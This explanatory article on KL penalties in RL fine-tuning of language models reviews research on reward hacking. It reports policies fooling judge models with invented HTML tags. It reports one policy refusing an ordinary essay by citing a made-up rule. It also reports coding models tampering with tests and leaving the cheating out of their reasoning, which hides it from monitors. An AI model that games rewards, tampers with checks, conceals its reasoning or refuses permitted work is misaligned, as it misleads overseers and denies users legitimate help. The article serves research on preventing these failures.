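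The main problem in these runs was the gap between the policy in training and the policy that had generated the text. Developers usually generate outputs with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. Hugging Face explains that the two programs can give noticeably different token probabilities even with identical parameters. Long tasks add to the gap because the trainer may update the model several times before an agent finishes, so the output comes partly from older versions.

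Small differences compound over a long output. If one program gives every token a probability 1% higher than the other, their probabilities for a 100-token output differ by a factor of 2.7, and for a 1,000-token output by a factor of about 21,000. In TMax, runs with fewer than five assistant turns showed no instability, and instability increased beyond ten turns. A penalty for distance from the reference model does not correct this error, because both versions of the policy could be equally far from the reference model and still disagree with each other.

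The newer remedies compare the policy in training with the one that generated the text. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, up to a cap such as 2. Masked importance sampling discards the update if the ratio falls outside a range such as 0.5 to 2. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use forms of masking.

Another method, DPPO, replaces PPO's probability ratio with the absolute change in a token's probability. PPO usually clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a ratio of 3, far outside that range, although its probability has changed by only 0.0002. A token that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83 and stays within the range, despite a change of 0.15. DPPO would treat the second change as larger.

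## Does a KL penalty guard against reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on the given reward while failing to do what its designers wanted. One original purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. A policy that stays there should have fewer errors to exploit, so the penalty could guard against reward hacking.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as occurring when training on a proxy reward leaves the true reward lower than it was for the reference model. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the reference model's outputs. In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they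 tried raised it to 16.81.

A KL penalty can therefore prevent severe damage. But the argument assumes that exploitable errors lie far from the reference model's usual text, and the 2019 summarizers are a counterexample.

### Copying in the 2019 summaries

Ziegler and colleagues' main trained summarizers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. An even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the source, beat the trained summarizers on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

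The KL penalty probably did little to discourage copying, because the reference model already copied sometimes. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time, and training raised this to 77.6%. A policy could make that change with a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats, which at β = 0.1 lowers the reward by about 0.12 standard deviations. On Reddit the share rose from 1.3% to 28.3%, which could require as little as 0.64 nats, or 0.02 standard deviations at β = 0.03. Copying three words is only a rough proxy for copying whole sentences, but the calculation shows that a policy can make an existing behavior much more common while incurring only a small penalty.

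The team defended the copying by arguing that it kept the summaries accurate. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Team members checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset. The trained model made only supported statements in 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with six and six for the reference model, and eight and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

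Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy does not explain this preference. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do. Collecting labels during training had made quality control harder, and the team did not catch the problem in time. They concluded that data quality was the main limit on their results.

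If they were right, the reward model had correctly learned what labelers chose, and the labelers' choices were at fault. Keeping the policy near familiar text cannot correct that kind of error. These runs used a fixed β, but an adaptive controller would have had the same weakness, since it regulates how far the policy drifts and not in which direction.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

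Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the other kind of error, in which the reward model wrongly predicts what its labelers would choose. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

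The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed a simple curve:

gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the setup, and b was smaller for larger proxy models. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score would peak at about 20 nats and return to its starting level at about 148 nats.

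Gao and colleagues trained policies with several values of β against a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, which ending the run sooner could also do. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

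Early stopping is still useful if a developer knows when to stop, but the proxy score does not show where the gold score peaks. The developer therefore needs some other measure of quality to choose β or a KL target. A target that works for one method may not suit another. Picking the best of 1,000 outputs by proxy score produces a KL of only 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL for a similar improvement.

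A more recent test had a similar result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B using the imitating model's scores as the reward, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies hacked the reward in similar ways, scoring highly with the training judge but not with the gold judge.

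Tests like these depend on the gold judge being right. In other runs, Liu and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty against judges that reasoned before scoring, and the policies learned to fool the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, as well. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays and added a note praising its refusal, and the gold judge gave this response 9, the top score.

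### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty could fail even at very small divergences. They split the proxy reward into true utility and error. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns.

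Suppose the reference model produces some exploit once in a million outputs and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000, when ordinary outputs average zero. A policy that raises the exploit to 1% of its outputs, and otherwise writes like the reference model, has a KL divergence of

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The exploit adds 10 to the average reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.008.

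A rarer and more extreme exploit adds even more reward for the same KL. If one output in ten billion scores a million, raising it to 0.01% of outputs adds 100 to the average reward and only 0.0013 nats to the KL. When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, there are always more extreme exploits like this, and Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy is almost always indistinguishable from the reference model, so its true utility is no better. Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, but a policy like this would barely raise the KL.

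Weakening the penalty does raise true utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Suppose utility and error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1 across the reference model's outputs. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), which raises average utility and average error by 1/β each. At β = 1, utility rises by 1 and the KL is 1 nat. At β = 0.5, utility rises by 2 and the KL is 4 nats. Half of the increase in proxy reward is error, but the other half is true utility, which keeps growing as β falls.

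Errors this harmless cannot explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation and concluded that the fall had another cause, most likely reward models failing on unfamiliar text. Kwa and colleagues also concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" mentions the controller in Ziegler et al. (2019) and suggests that a policy held at a finite KL would probably end up with no more true utility than the reference model if the reward errors are heavy-tailed. To gain more reward without more KL, the policy has to make its exploits more extreme while either using them less often or giving up some quality elsewhere. Once exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than using exploits less often. This is a conjecture about where training would lead, since the theorems show only that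 bad policies exist. At its initial rate, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear only about twice in a run of two million outputs, as in 2019, so PPO might never amplify it.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above average, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of outputs would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. They found nothing like the one-in-a-million example, though they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts and so could not rule out a worse exploit.

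### Measuring drift differently

Laidlaw and colleagues agree with keeping the policy close to the reference model but propose two changes to how the distance is measured. The first is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages π/ρ − 1 over the policy's outputs instead of log(π/ρ). In the one-in-a-million example, the policy is 10,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the exploit, so log(π/ρ) is 9.2 nats for each exploit and π/ρ − 1 is 9,999. Averaged over all outputs, the KL is 0.082 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

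They prove that if proxy reward rises by at least λ√χ², true reward is no lower than the reference model's. λ = σ√(1 − c²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and c is its correlation with the true reward, both measured on the reference model's outputs. Suppose the proxy in the example is perfect except for the exploit, and true reward has a standard deviation of 1. Then λ is about 1 and the penalty, λ√χ², is √100, or 10, which cancels the exploit's entire gain.

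In the RLHF experiment, the chi-squared penalty had a small advantage over KL. The best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. Results varied between seeds by 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL.

The second change matters for tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a situation and what it does there, instead of the probabilities of each action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, yet the patient's blood glucose would move far outside the healthy range. On a scale where higher is better, the reference policy scored −72.6, a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave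 −47.6.

The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that writes a single reply, but they differ for agents that use tools over many turns. Some developers have stopped using a reference penalty for such agents.

### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent reward hacking without necessarily keeping the policy close to where it started. They argue that exploits often lie at sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the policy loses much of it. Gradient regularization moves training toward flatter regions by penalizing the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters.

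They compared this with a KL penalty and with reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The table gives win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, and test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, both as percentages.

| Task and reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
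|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
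| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped whenever another model supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% when it was trained with a language model judge. Smaller policies trained with the same judge and no penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. When fixed rules checked the answers, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. This fits with many developers' choice to drop the penalty for verifiable rewards.

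Gradient regularization came first in every row, though resets did slightly better in one repeat of the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment, which had the most accurate reward model. The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, but language models choose among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor a wrong answer if the reward is flat around that answer.

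The reset results are harder to explain by KL alone. Each reset multiplies the best policy's probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so three rounds should have the same effect as one round with β a third as large. Yet when the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, no fixed β they tried matched the resets. The win rate was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. The outcome evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the best policy for a given β.

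Developers can also penalize exploits directly. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty to a growing list whenever training reveals a new exploit. This suits exploits that recur across many replies, for which the KL penalty may be no larger than for a modest change of style. But each exploit can spread until a penalty on the list covers it.

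### Coding models that learned to cheat

A verifiable reward is usually bounded, since a program can do no better than pass every test. This rules out exploits with unlimited scores, but a program that cheats the tests can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. The best-policy formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so if the reference model cheats ten times as often as it solves the problem, the best policy will too, whatever the value of β.

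Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that models learned to cheat both with and without a KL penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained open models in coding environments with known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them. The problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them at the start.

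In a follow-up that June, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that the penalty made Olmo-3-32B's written reasoning a less faithful account of what the model did, in all three training runs with different random seeds. In a typical unfaithful output, the model cheated without mentioning it. Qwen-2.5-32B often did this without the penalty and nearly always did it with the penalty.

Golechha and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning about a cheat differs from the reference model's reasoning and so increases the KL penalty. If the model can find the cheat without describing it, omitting the description lowers the penalty without reducing the reward. Applying the KL penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Adding a small penalty for unfaithfulness made the reasoning faithful, although the models still cheated. The researchers call the work preliminary and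 do not know whether leading developers train under similar conditions. But in their experiments, a penalty meant to keep models close to ordinary text made cheating harder for a human or automated monitor to spot.

### Where the two sides differ

Supporters of the penalty expect exploits to be rare under the reference model, so a policy would have to drift far from it to reach them. This depends partly on how developers prepared the reference model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a number game in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. When about 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, large models cheated nearly 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned without those examples did not. If a reference model cheats in 1% of its outputs, a policy that always cheats needs a KL of only 4.6 nats, which is less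 than the 2019 targets for a change of style.

The two studies also disagree on whether the penalty does more than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the true score at equal KL. But Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping with every method in the AlpacaFarm runs, and the KL penalty still beat no penalty by four to nine percentage points. This suggests that the penalty has a separate benefit, unless their stopping rule missed when the unpenalized policies performed best.
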